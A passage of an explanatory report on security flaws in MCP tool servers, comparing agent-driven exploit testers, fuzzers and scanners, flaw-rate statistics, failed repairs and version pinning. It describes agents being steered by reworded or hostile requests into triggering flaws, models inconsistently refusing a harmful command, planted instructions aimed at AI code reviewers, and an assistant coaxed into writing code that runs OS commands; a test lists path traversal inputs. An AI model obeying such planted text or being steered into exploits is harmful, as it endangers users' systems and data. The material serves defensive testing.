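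A model's outright refusals are no more dependable. Radosevich and Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Audit*, asked Claude 3.7 to add a line to a user's startup file that would open the computer to outsiders. Claude refused when the command was encoded but carried out a plainly written version after mentioning the risk. Llama 3.3 refused only requests with openly harmful words such as "hack" or "steal". Radosevich and Halloran warn that testing a model's refusals can create a false sense of security.

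Those models are old now, but Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested five newer and older models as the agent. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and judging the requests, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on between 83 and 88 of 130 vulnerable servers, whichever model played the agent. The choice of model for writing the requests mattered far more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, the count never exceeded two because the model refused to write them, but an attacker can use a different model. None of the five agent models was among the strongest, so the best current agents may resist better, but a handler can't identify which agent is calling it.

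### What the 260-server benchmark measures

With the full GPT-5.4 model, VIPER-MCP succeeded on 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers. It raised no false alarms on another 130 servers, in which two security experts had each found no exploitable flaws of this kind.

Sun and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed to see what each contributed. Without the queries that match alerts to tools, the system succeeded on only 85 of the vulnerable servers, often because it targeted the wrong tool. It succeeded on 77 when it chose earlier attempts at random instead of by score, and on 86 when one general way of rewording requests replaced the two specialised ones. The results suggest that a taint alert alone does not give a tester enough information to confirm a flaw, and that most of the difficulty is in steering the agent.

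The figure of 120 is inflated because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten failures to types of flaw that the system doesn't cover, such as SQL injection. VIPER-MCP is unlikely to have discovered flaws of those types itself, so the failures were probably all among the other 63 servers, whose flaws came from public records. If so, it found the flaws in 53 of those 63 servers (84%), including every flaw of the three types it looks for.

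Even the 63 are a favourable sample, because Sun and colleagues left out servers in languages that VIPER-MCP can't analyse and managed to run all the rest.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 130 harmless servers came from the collection of 39,884, where VIPER-MCP reported only 106 new flaws. At that rate, most samples of 130 servers would produce no reports, correct or false. Checking the reports it makes on servers chosen by someone else would be more informative.

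### Scanners that don't read the code

Sun and colleagues ran two other scanners on the same 260 servers. Radosevich and Halloran's MCPSafetyScanner connects to a running server but doesn't read its code. One of its agents lists the server's tools and other features and looks for ways to misuse them, a second searches the web and research papers for similar problems and remedies, and a third writes a report. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can use fixed text patterns, a language model, a commercial Cisco service, or a combination of these. In this test, it used GPT-5.4 to judge tool descriptions and other information about the server.

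| Scanner | Evidence used in this test | Vulnerable servers flagged (of 130) | Harmless servers flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Source code and a live test | 120 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | A live server without its code | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's scanner | Descriptions and server information | 35 | 32 |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged more harmless servers than vulnerable ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged almost equal numbers of each. In this sample, a warning from either scanner gave almost no indication of whether the code had a flaw.

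Both tended to flag tools as unsafe merely because they were powerful. MCPSafetyScanner reported ordinary access to files or programs as a sign of compromise, partly because Radosevich and Halloran designed it to describe what an attacker could do with a server's tools, whereas Sun and colleagues changed its instructions to get a yes-or-no verdict. A report that a file server could overwrite the list of people allowed to log in remotely is useful to someone choosing permissions, even if the handler contains no mistake.

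The two scanners miss vulnerabilities because neither analyses the code between the argument and the sink, which in bytebot is a shell command. The choice of vulnerable servers also favours VIPER-MCP in this comparison.

Cisco's scanner has a source-code mode that this test didn't use. According to Cisco, this mode traces a tool's parameters through the code and has a model compare the tool's behaviour with its documentation. This is a sensible way to find an email tool that secretly copies messages to a stranger. It is less suited to finding accidental flaws, because a tool with a command injection flaw may behave exactly as described when the input is normal. When Zha and colleagues used the scanner to compare code with descriptions on their 100 servers, it made two reports, both false.

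Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (*ToFu*, 2026) ran the scanner's text patterns, judge and source-code mode together on 273 servers. The scanner flagged 46 of them, 29 on the patterns alone. Many of the patterns matched words describing what a tool can do, such as sending email, rather than flaws in its input checks.

Probing a server from outside works better when the weakness is visible from there. A missing login, for example, is evident as soon as the server answers an unauthenticated request. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them live and found at least one authentication weakness on 380. In all, the study identified 68 flaws serious enough to report.

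### The 253 flaws reported in October 2026

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026), published on 13 October, reported verified flaws on 118 MCP servers. The figures come from a paper by Ananto and colleagues, published four days earlier, that presents ToFu, a testing program.

ToFu runs each tool without an agent, using a large number of generated values, a method called fuzzing. It assumes that an attacker may control any argument. Most fuzzers watch for crashes, but a tool that reads a forbidden file usually returns normally. ToFu therefore has a language model read the tool's description and choose from 74 prepared checks. For example, a tool that takes screenshots of web pages should refuse an address that refers to a file on the server's disk, but one such tool returned a screenshot of the file.

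On Python servers, ToFu also records which files, programs and network addresses the tool touches. It has no such recorder for JavaScript servers, so it relies on the tool's external behaviour, mostly whether the tool accepted a value it should have rejected.

The program produced 508 candidates. Ananto and colleagues reproduced the behaviour, read the code, and considered what each server was for, so that they wouldn't fault a script runner for running scripts. They rejected 103 candidates as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253:

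| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Sending private data out | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

"Verified" means that the researchers reproduced and reviewed the behaviour, not that an attack would work on every installation. The headline number also covers very different dangers. In reflected output, a tool repeats part of its input without making it safe for display, which matters mainly if a browser shows the result. Log injection lets an attacker forge log entries by submitting a value with line breaks, and the paper rates it as low impact when the log is used only for debugging.

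Only 74 of the flaws are path traversal, SSRF or command injection, and 64 of those are path traversal. Hou and colleagues' survey confirmed no cases of path traversal, so these 64 support the suspicion that it overlooked a common type of flaw.

### A second team runs VIPER-MCP

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers, providing an outside check that the original benchmark lacks. Its taint analysis flagged 48 servers, and its agent confirmed a flaw on 11. ToFu had also flagged seven of those 11. On the other four, VIPER-MCP had "exploited" tools whose purpose is to run code or scripts, which Sun and colleagues exclude from their definition of a flaw. The sample is small, but four wrong reports out of 11 is much worse than none on 130 servers. A person evidently needs to apply the exclusion.

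It also failed to confirm an SSRF flaw that it had itself discovered in the server directus-mcp, and which is on Sun and colleagues' list of new CVEs. In the second team's run, the taint analysis found the path, but the agent called the tool with a harmless public address, so the test didn't trigger the flaw. ToFu found it by sending hostile addresses without going through an agent.

Both methods vary from run to run. Ananto and colleagues note that VIPER-MCP's agent makes different choices each time, even on the setting meant to make it most predictable. Three runs of ToFu each gave about 430 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three.

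A test that triggers the flaw is much stronger evidence than one that fails to. To check whether a handler is safe, developers should call it directly with hostile values, as ToFu does, and more than once. A test through an agent can then show a sceptical maintainer that hostile text on a web page could trigger the same flaw.

### Servers that won't run and tests that do damage

Many servers can't be tested this way. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 repositories that contained tools. They could install the server and list its tools for 482 of them, and only 273 completed at least one call. The others crashed, or needed an account or another service. On a server for Sitecore, a website-management system, all 123 tools ran but only one succeeded, because the rest failed at the login.

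This is a bigger problem for surveys than for maintainers, who normally have the accounts and databases their own server needs. But maintainers should use test accounts and copies of the data, because a successful test causes the harm it checks for. During the fuzzing, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and a third kept starting programs without limit. Ananto and colleagues cite such incidents as a reason to run these tests inside a sandbox.

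Some flaws also have no visible effect during an ordinary call. Fuzzing one input at a time is unlikely to reveal a time-of-check to time-of-use race, or a pattern that fails on one rare spelling. About a fifth of the servers that only the static scanners flagged had such flaws, which are easier to find by reading the code.

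## How common exploitable flaws are and what a scanner warning is worth

Published figures for the share of tool servers with flaws range from more than half to well under 1%. Some studies counted dangerous calls, others counted a scanner's warnings, and others counted confirmed flaws. The true share matters to anyone who runs a scanner, because when few servers are flawed, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms.

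### What each study counted

| Study | Servers | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 2,614 | 34% of servers | Code that uses calls related to command injection |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | 27,123 reports | Reports from SCAN-MCP, nearly all unchecked |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | 87 servers (0.56%) | Servers with a path that expert review confirmed |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | 106 flaws (at most 0.27% of servers) | New flaws with a harmful effect in a live test |

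The 34% comes from a survey by Endor Labs, the security vendor that published Kennedy's article. A server can use a risky call without having a flaw. The same survey found that 82% of servers use file operations prone to path traversal, and a server with `read_note` would count towards that figure even though `read_note` checks every path before opening the file.

Zha and colleagues confirmed 83% of SCAN-MCP's reports in a 100-server sample, but they warn against applying that rate to the full collection, which would give over 22,000 flaws. The sample averaged only 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools accounted for none of the sample's tool-chain reports, but 31% of those in the full collection. Several reports may also describe the same defect.

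Unchecked reports don't explain the whole gap, though. Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 flaws on 100 servers, while the confirmed rates in the surveys by Hou and by Sun were 0.76 and 0.27 flaws per 100 servers. Part of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define a flaw. One of SCAN-MCP's case studies is an `execute_command` tool that runs whatever it receives. Zha and colleagues count this as a flaw, but Sun and colleagues exclude tools meant to run commands.

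The two large surveys also surely missed many flaws, so their confirmed counts are lower bounds. Hou and colleagues confirmed only high-risk results that met a strict standard, and Sun and colleagues counted only new flaws of three types. If 0.56% of the servers in their collection were flawed, that would be about 225 servers, more than twice the number of flaws they found.

Measured flaw rates also depend on which servers a survey covers. *Exposed by Design* reported 68 flaws on 414 internet-facing servers, or about 16 per 100 servers. That population changes quickly, with 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappearing within three days. Most surveys instead cover public code, much of which hardly anyone uses, so the share of flawed repositories may be very different from the share of users at risk.

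### Correcting a count for false alarms

Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry with pattern rules, then checked a sample of the warnings by hand. The scanner flagged 152 servers (1.06%) for command injection, but only 7 of the 42 warnings Kraishan checked were real. Correcting for false warnings gives an estimate of 0.18%, or about 25 servers with the flaw.

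For SSRF, the correction was much smaller, from 1.33% to 0.95%. That is still about 136 servers, whereas Hou and colleagues confirmed only two SSRF flaws in a slightly larger collection, probably because their reviewers were stricter about whether the caller controlled the destination. Hand-checked results from two studies are therefore comparable only if the reviewers apply the same standard. Kraishan similarly points out that uncorrected figures may differ because of the scanners as much as because of the servers.

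The share of servers reported as flawed can depend more on whether missing authentication counts as a flaw than on any scanner setting. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, a follow-up to the study by Oliveira and Fiser, matched 9,695 servers with the earlier findings and flagged 5,832 of them (60%). Excluding servers whose only problem was missing authentication left 2,259 (23%). The article calls the remaining issues confirmed, but it describes no new manual review, and the earlier study had confirmed only 93 flaws by hand.

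### The 43% and other doubtful percentages

The widely repeated claim that 43% of MCP servers have command injection flaws comes from *MCP Servers* (March 2025), a blog post by the security-testing company Equixly. The company had assessed "some of the most popular" servers over about a month, but it didn't state how many, which ones or how it tested them.

The post states that 43% of the tested servers contained command injection flaws, and it gives 30% for SSRF, 22% for path traversal and 5% for other problems. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which shares of servers would do only by coincidence, because one server can have several flaws and another none. The figures look more like shares of the flaws that Equixly found. If so, they don't show how many servers were safe or how many flaws there were in total.

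The 43% is unremarkable when read that way. Shi and colleagues examined 53 disclosed flaws, of which 27 (51%) were command injection. In tests from October 2026, Ananto and colleagues verified flaws on 118 of 273 servers, which is also 43%, but only three of the 253 flaws were command injection.

Li and Gao report that 4.44% of servers on the marketplace mcp.so were vulnerable. The figure is 377 flagged servers divided by 8,484, which they describe as the number of tools they extracted. If that description is right, the percentage isn't a share of servers.

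Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of 19,000 repositories, or 4%, contain exploitable flaws. They took a random sample of 2,287 AI-generated warnings, confirmed 93 (4.1%), and applied that rate to the number of repositories. But 4.1% is the share of warnings that were real, so they should have applied it to the roughly 15,000 warnings they sampled from. That gives about 610 flaws, in at most 610 repositories. The error is modest only because there were almost as many warnings as repositories.

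These studies don't support one overall figure. At least half a percent of public servers probably have a serious flaw that an expert would confirm. The true share could be many times higher, especially if path traversal is as common as the tests by Ananto and colleagues suggest.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 servers and 56 of them are flawed, matching the 0.56% that Hou and colleagues confirmed. The scanner flags 94% of the flawed servers, which was MCP-BiFlow's recall on known flaws. Assume it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

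| | Flawed servers | Sound servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 53 | 497 | 550 |
| No warning | 3 | 9,447 | 9,450 |
| Total | 56 | 9,944 | 10,000 |

Only 53 of the 550 warnings, about one in ten, are real. The scanner correctly passes the great majority of sound servers, but there are so many of them that a small error rate produces hundreds of false alarms.

On a benchmark with 130 flawed and 130 sound servers, the same scanner would flag about 122 of the flawed servers and six or seven of the sound ones, so 95% of its warnings would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though nine in ten warnings would be false in a marketplace that used the scanner.

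Raising the scanner's recall would hardly change the share of its warnings that are real. Even if it caught all 56 flawed servers, that share would stay at about 10%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 35%. Small tests can't measure such low false-alarm rates well. For example, a scanner that wrongly flags 2% of sound servers still has about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 130 sound servers.

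The 5% is an assumption, but the result is in line with what researchers have found. Hou and colleagues confirmed flaws on 87 of the 424 servers with candidate findings, about one in five. The confirmed share was one in six for Kraishan's command-injection warnings and one in 25 for the AI-generated warnings that Oliveira and Fiser sampled.

A warning that is probably false can still be worth reading. In the example, the reader checks 550 servers instead of 10,000 and misses only three flaws. But publishing the 550 as a list of vulnerable servers would be unfair, and a marketplace that removed them all would remove nine sound servers for every flawed one. Kraishan suggests letting only the more precise rules, such as the one for dependencies with no fixed version, block a change automatically. Command-injection warnings should go through data-flow analysis before anyone reads them.

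### How much a warning changes the odds

There is a quicker way to do this calculation, which also works when the share of flawed servers is different:

```
odds after a warning = odds before × (true-alarm rate ÷ false-alarm rate)
```

The true-alarm rate is the share of flawed servers that the scanner flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound servers that it flags. In the example, the ratio of the first to the second is 94% ÷ 5%, or about 19, so a warning raises the odds that a server is flawed from about 1:178 to about 1:9.

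A ratio of 1 means that a warning carries no information. Two of the scanners that Sun and colleagues tested came close to that:

| Scanner | Flawed servers flagged | Sound servers flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner, judging descriptions | 26.9% | 24.6% | 1.09 |
| MCPSafetyScanner, probing without the code | 36.2% | 43.1% | 0.84 |

If 56 in 10,000 servers are flawed, a warning from Cisco's scanner raises the estimated probability that the flagged server is flawed to 61 in 10,000, while a warning from MCPSafetyScanner lowers it to 47 in 10,000. With only 130 servers in each group, both differences could easily be due to chance, so a warning from MCPSafetyScanner is not evidence that a server is safe. Neither scanner was designed to trace data through code, so this result doesn't show how well they do other jobs, such as spotting a hostile tool description.

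A server with a command injection flaw almost always contains a call that can start a program. Based on Endor Labs' figure of 34%, about a third of other servers contain one too, so finding such a call roughly triples the odds that a server has the flaw. Finding none is more informative, because a server that never starts another program, even through a library, can't have the flaw.

A second check further raises the odds that a warning is real. When Oliveira and Fiser had another AI model review the 2,287 warnings, it kept 438, of which 93 were real. If the review discarded no real flaws, it raised the share of warnings that were real from about 4% to 21%, which multiplied the odds by about six. If it discarded 40% of the real flaws, the worst case that Oliveira and Fiser consider, it multiplied the odds by closer to four.

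A second scanner usually adds less evidence than its own ratio suggests, because two scanners that react to the same shell call tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a clean scan shows

In the example, 9,450 servers get no warning, and about three of them are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 56 in 10,000 to less than 4 in 10,000. Most of the reassurance comes from flaws being rare to begin with, since a program that called every server clean would be right 99.4% of the time.

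The scanner's recall also matters a lot. Semgrep found a quarter of the 32 known flaws in the test by Hou and colleagues. A scanner that found a quarter of the flawed servers here would miss 42 of the 56. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw only from 56 to about 44 in 10,000. CodeQL's default queries found one of the 32 flaws, and a scanner with that recall would miss 54 of the 56 servers.

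Recall on known flaws may overstate how well a scanner performs, and recall is hard to measure on ordinary code. Kraishan inspected 120 files without warnings and found real problems in two (1.7%). In both, a server forwarded the caller's credentials to another service. The scanner had checked almost 250,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in about 4,000, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. The sample contained no missed command injection, but 120 files are too few to rule out a flaw that affects a fraction of a percent of servers.

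A clean result also covers only the types of flaw the scanner looks for and the code it read. Kraishan's rules had no category for path traversal, and the scan included at most 40 files from each repository. A scan report should list the rules that ran and the files that the scanner skipped or couldn't parse, so that readers can tell a sound server from one the scanner barely examined.

The remaining risk adds up when an organisation installs many servers. If a company picks 50 at random from a population where 0.56% are flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 25%. If a scan of all 50 then produces no warnings, that chance falls to about 2% with the scanner in the example, but only to about 20% with one that finds a quarter of the flaws. Since 0.56% is a lower bound, the real chances are probably higher.

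## Repairing flaws and controlling what gets installed

A confirmed flaw stays dangerous until the maintainers repair it and users install the repaired version. Some repairs leave the flaw exploitable, and others work but users never learn they need them. Even a server that a company has reviewed can start running different code under the same version number.

### How maintainers repaired 53 flaws

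In the same July 2026 paper that examined tool descriptions, Shi and colleagues traced what happened to 53 disclosed flaws in 45 MCP servers. They took 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from problem reports on GitHub. In 43 cases, untrusted input reached a sink, including 27 cases of command injection and nine of path traversal. Of the other ten, six involved unauthorized access and four involved DNS rebinding.

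Maintainers repaired 41 of the flaws. In 19 cases they switched to a safer implementation, and in 17 they cleaned or checked the input. They removed the feature in three cases and isolated it in two.

The average repair changed 204 lines across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Shi and colleagues conclude that repairs are seldom a small local change, and use this to argue for their own defence, which works through tool descriptions. But a few large rewrites can greatly raise an average, and a commit that fixes a flaw often includes other work. The core of the `git_diff` repair was two short checks.

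Repairs took 37 days on average, counting from the first public report, so the figure excludes any time when only the maintainers knew about the flaw. For example, the reference Git server's argument injection went unfixed for more than five months after Cyata reported it to Anthropic. Flaws still unrepaired when the study ended had been public for 92 days on average.

Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. Maintainers had not repaired the other 12 flaws, although they had replied to reports of nine of them. About 30% of the flaws (16 of 53) were therefore probably still exploitable at the end of the study.

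### Why repairs fail

Some repairs reduce the harm without removing the cause, as with Langflow's automatic login, which gave anonymous callers tokens that were originally valid for 365 days. In *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), a bulletin of 2 July, IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

In another bulletin that day, IBM (2026) described how an attacker could combine the login with a function that runs submitted code (CVE-2026-9198). In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

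As Trent notes, the early fixes only made the tokens expire sooner, which hardly hinders an attacker who needs only a minute to run a command. In October IBM acknowledged "an incomplete remediation". Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turned automatic login off by default. Users who followed the July advice and kept the default settings remained exposed for another 16 weeks.

Other repairs fail because they rely on incomplete blocklists. A guard on Langflow's public workflows was meant to block components that can run code, but IBM (2026) found that its list lacked several of them (CVE-2026-13448). IBM's *Incomplete Security Scanner Blocklist Enables Network-Based Code Execution* describes how a scanner for user-submitted code blocked Python's `subprocess` but not `socket` or `urllib`, which open network connections. Langflow ran the submitted code during the check and then reported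 it as validated.

A good guard may also cover only one of several routes to the same sink. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, from August, includes three examples:

- Langflow's old addresses for building workflows still worked, but they lacked the ownership check on the new one. Any logged-in user could run another customer's private workflows.
- Langflow had a guard against SSRF, but the code that sets up connections to AI models never called it.
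- A function that decides when an MCP caller needs a key overlooked the default setting, "none". With an optional component switched on, it treated anonymous callers as the administrator. This was itself an incomplete fix of an earlier flaw.

### Testing the repair and searching for the same mistake

A regression test repeats the attack automatically, so that the developer finds out if the flaw survives the repair or comes back later. For the `read_note` handler, it could look like this:

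```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", [
    "../diary.txt",
    "../notes_private/tax.txt",
    "/etc/passwd",
    "link_to_diary",    # a symlink that the test setup creates
])
def test_escape_is_refused(name):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="Outside the notes folder"):
        read_note(name)

def test_ordinary_note_still_opens():
    assert "milk" in read_note("shopping.txt")
```

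The developer should also run the first test on the old code, where it has to fail. If it passes, it isn't testing the flaw. The last test catches a repair that refuses everything.

The test has to check what an attacker can gain. For Langflow, it should start a fresh installation with the default settings, request a session without a password, and fail if the server grants the session. That test would have failed on every version up to 1.12.8, whereas a test that checks whether a token expires within an hour could have passed on some of them.

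A regression test covers only the routes its author thought of, so the developer also needs to search the project for the same mistake elsewhere. In the Langflow case, that means listing everything that builds a workflow, or everything that contacts a user-supplied address, and confirming that each one calls the guard. A scanner rule for the dangerous call is a good start, and it can then check future changes. Old interfaces deserve particular attention because developers tend to forget them while attackers can still call them.

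The search is worth extending to related projects. The `--output` flaw in the reference Git server was found in an unrelated Git server nine months after the fix, and JPMorgan's SSRF flaw came in when the bank adapted someone else's code.

### Servers and patches written by AI

An AI model can write the patch, the test and the search rule in a few minutes. Shi and colleagues did not record which servers or repairs AI had written, so their figures can't be used to compare the quality of AI's work with that of people.

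A flaw in Langflow shows one risk of letting AI write tool code on request. Langflow's built-in assistant can write new workflow components, and according to The Hacker News, a user with few privileges could get it to write one that ran operating system commands on the server (CVE-2026-110193, severity 8.8 out of 10). The code scanner that should have caught this missed some patterns. The assistant's code should have been trusted no more than code from the user, since the user decided what it did.

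The main risk with patches is probably a wrong diagnosis. When models in the code-review test by Yang and colleagues missed a flaw, they often reported a different problem in the right file. A model that writes a patch from such a report will repair the wrong thing. If it also writes the test, the test may pass because it checks for the same wrong problem. For example, if the flaw is an anonymous login but the report blames a token that lasts too long, a model could shorten the token's life, test the new limit, and leave the login open. It is safer to write the test from the original attack, before anyone proposes a patch, and to have someone other than the patch's author check it.

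### Patches that nobody announces

Users can act on a repair only if they hear about it. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with over 218,000 stars on GitHub. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, found that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows machine while OpenCode was logging in to the server. OpenCode is a host, not a tool server, but the flaw was an honest developer's mistake that allowed ordinary command injection.

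Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Pillar disclosed the flaw privately at the end of August 2026. About a month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Anomaly still patched the flaw on 28 September, in version 1.18.33, without a CVE or a security advisory. Pillar published its findings on 19 October.

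Many companies use programs that compare installed versions with public lists of known flaws. Without an entry on those lists, the programs could not warn anyone running version 1.18.32. Attackers could still have found the flaw during those three weeks by studying the patch, because OpenCode's code is public. Keeping quiet therefore mainly kept the information from the people who needed to update.

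An advisory would also have helped developers who wanted to copy the repair. The crucial change in the patch was an update to a library that had passed web addresses to PowerShell, a Windows shell, without quoting them properly. The patch also added a check on the type of web address, which looks like the fix. A developer who copied only that check would have kept the flaw, because the attack also worked with an address that began with `https:`.

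Anomaly may be right that users shouldn't connect to servers they don't trust. That is a reason to rate the flaw lower than Pillar's 9.8 out of 10, but not to leave it out of the public record.

### Where each scan belongs

A scan's usefulness depends on when it runs. Early on, the results reach the developer while they still remember the code and can change it easily. A later scan covers the exact software that users will run, but the person who reads the results may be unable to fix the flaws.

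| Stage | Useful checks | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| While coding | Fast pattern rules in the editor | None, since the developer can deal with the warning at once |
| On each change | Rules for banned calls, regression tests, review by an AI model | A new banned call or a failed test |
| At release | Taint analysis of the whole project, hostile values sent directly to each tool, a search for known flaws in dependencies | A confirmed flaw |
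| At the registry | The publisher's identity, and a review of the code and tool descriptions in each update | A confirmed flaw or malicious code |
| Before installation | Known flaws in the exact version and its dependencies, the permissions it needs | A serious flaw without a repair, or more access than the task requires |

Slow tests should run at release, because they take 15 minutes or more and few projects can wait that long on every small change. A maintainer who has just repaired a flaw should run them sooner.

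A registry should be the most cautious about blocking a server on a warning alone, since most of its warnings are likely to be false. It can send a warning to the maintainer, ask a person to check it, and publish only what that person confirms.

### What registries check

A listing in the official MCP Registry is little evidence that a server's code is secure. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, publishers must prove they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a domain. The registry leaves scanning server code to others. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, which doesn't cover a legitimate server with a command injection flaw.

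Even the registry's ownership check has failed. For a server packaged as a container image, the registry checks that a label in the image names the server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, if the site hosting the image returned a "too many requests" error, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry, so publishers could list images they didn't control. For every other type of package, the registry already treated an unsuccessful reply as an error. Version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw.

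Docker (2025) applies more checks to the servers in its catalogue. It ties each server that it builds to one Git commit and signs its image. Every night, a program looks for changes in the original projects and proposes an update for each server whose project has changed. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then review the changes. A finding of critical severity blocks the update, while high and medium findings only produce a warning.

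The code under review may contain instructions aimed at the reviewing model, so Docker doesn't trust the reviewers either. They get a read-only copy of the code, no direct internet access and no passwords or keys. In December 2025 Docker's staff were still reading the reports themselves. The reviews had found several logic errors that affected security, but no malicious code. Docker doesn't say how many false alarms there were, so it is hard to judge how well the reviewers work.

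Smithery, a large marketplace, announced in April 2025 that a tool called MCP-Scan would check every listed server, with the results shown on the server's page. *Registry-level MCP security* (2025) describes this as a scan of tool descriptions. Such a scan could expose a hostile description, but it wouldn't find a missing guard in a handler.

Companies can also run a private registry. The registry software documented by Agentic Community scans each server at registration and disables any it flags as unsafe. By default it uses only YARA, a tool that matches patterns in text and files. These patterns often flag servers just for being powerful, so a company that keeps the default will probably have to re-enable some sound servers by hand. Bishop Fox recommends an internal registry in which people review community packages before adopting them, pin the version, and review again before each update.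 It cites postmark-mcp, an email package that had a clean history until one added line began sending the attacker a copy of every outgoing email.

### Why a fixed version number may not fix the software

Reviewing a server achieves little if the computer later runs different code. The usual advice is to pin the server, which means naming an exact version in the host's settings. In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi shows how to add the version number and calls this "the entire fix."

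Tests by Corelight, a network-security company, contradict this. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had touched its settings. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed versions, including the MCP development kit and the libraries for encryption and login tokens.

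The cause was in how the launcher installs a server. A server's package usually declares a range of acceptable versions for each library it needs:

```
web-client>=2.0
text-tools>=1.4
```

A pin such as `notes-server@1.4.0` keeps the notes server and these two lines from changing, but the libraries can still change. Corelight's assistants started their servers with `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages. Whenever `uvx` rebuilt a server's environment, it chose the library versions again from PyPI. In one week, it started one server 162 times, mostly from a stored copy, but it built a new copy about every two days.

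Hijacked releases of popular libraries may be online for only minutes or hours, and a computer that rebuilds often is more likely to download one in that time. Changes in the installed libraries also make scans less reliable, because a report from Monday may describe libraries that the server no longer uses on Wednesday.

Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build.

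A lock file solves the problem by recording one exact version of every library, including the libraries that other libraries need. It can also record a hash of each file:

```
web-client==2.3.1 --hash=sha256:6b1f...
text-tools==1.4.2 --hash=sha256:e07a...
```

The installer computes the hash of each download and stops if it differs from the recorded one, so it detects a file that an attacker has replaced without changing the version number. Hashes also identify the server's own code more reliably than Git tags. Docker points out that someone can delete a tag such as `v1.4.0` and recreate it on a different commit, whereas a commit's hash depends on its contents.

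A lock file helps only if the installer reads it. One community server in Corelight's tests had a lock file with hashes, but `uvx` ignored it and used the declared version ranges. Narrower ranges aren't a substitute for a lock file. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that attackers published their malicious code as small "patch" releases, which even a narrow range such as `~1.2.3` accepts.

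Corelight then froze five servers. It chose a commit for each, installed once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks, and had the assistant start the installed program directly:

```json
{ "command": "/opt/notes-server/.venv/bin/notes-server" }
```

Over the next two weeks the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages never changed. For a container image, naming its digest (a hash of the whole image) in the host's settings can have the same effect. The publisher can move a tag such as `latest` to a new image, so naming a tag doesn't have this effect.

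Freezing also keeps old flaws in place. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have installed that day. Someone has to check the locked versions against new advisories, update them, run the tests and freeze the result again. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has the servers he maintains checked every night and updates them the next morning if the check finds a flaw. A small team may manage only a weekly check, but that is still better than letting the launcher select the versions.

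### What OWASP and the NSA ask of developers

Two sets of official guidance appeared in 2026. OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, published *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026) on 16 February. The NSA published its information sheet in May, for both developers and organisations that adopt MCP.

OWASP asks for strong authentication and authorization, strict input validation, separation between users' sessions, and hardened deployment. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide* lists eight areas in all, from architecture to governance. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the guide requires the login standard OAuth 2.1 and forbids "token passthrough", in which a server forwards a caller's credentials to another service. It also calls for cryptographic signatures to protect tools from tampering.

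The NSA's sheet also recommends validation, access control and isolation. It says handlers should check each value against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the program will use it, and a server should refuse to pass on a value whose origin is unclear. The sheet puts more emphasis on running servers over time than OWASP's summary does. It tells organisations to choose projects that are still maintained, give them the strictest code audit available, log every call with its exact parameters, and search their own networks for servers without a login.

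Both documents recommend signatures, but for different purposes. The NSA wants signed messages with an expiry time, so that nobody can alter a tool call or resend it later. This wouldn't have helped in the Kubernetes case, because the hostile argument came from the user's own host, which would have signed it with the rest of the call.

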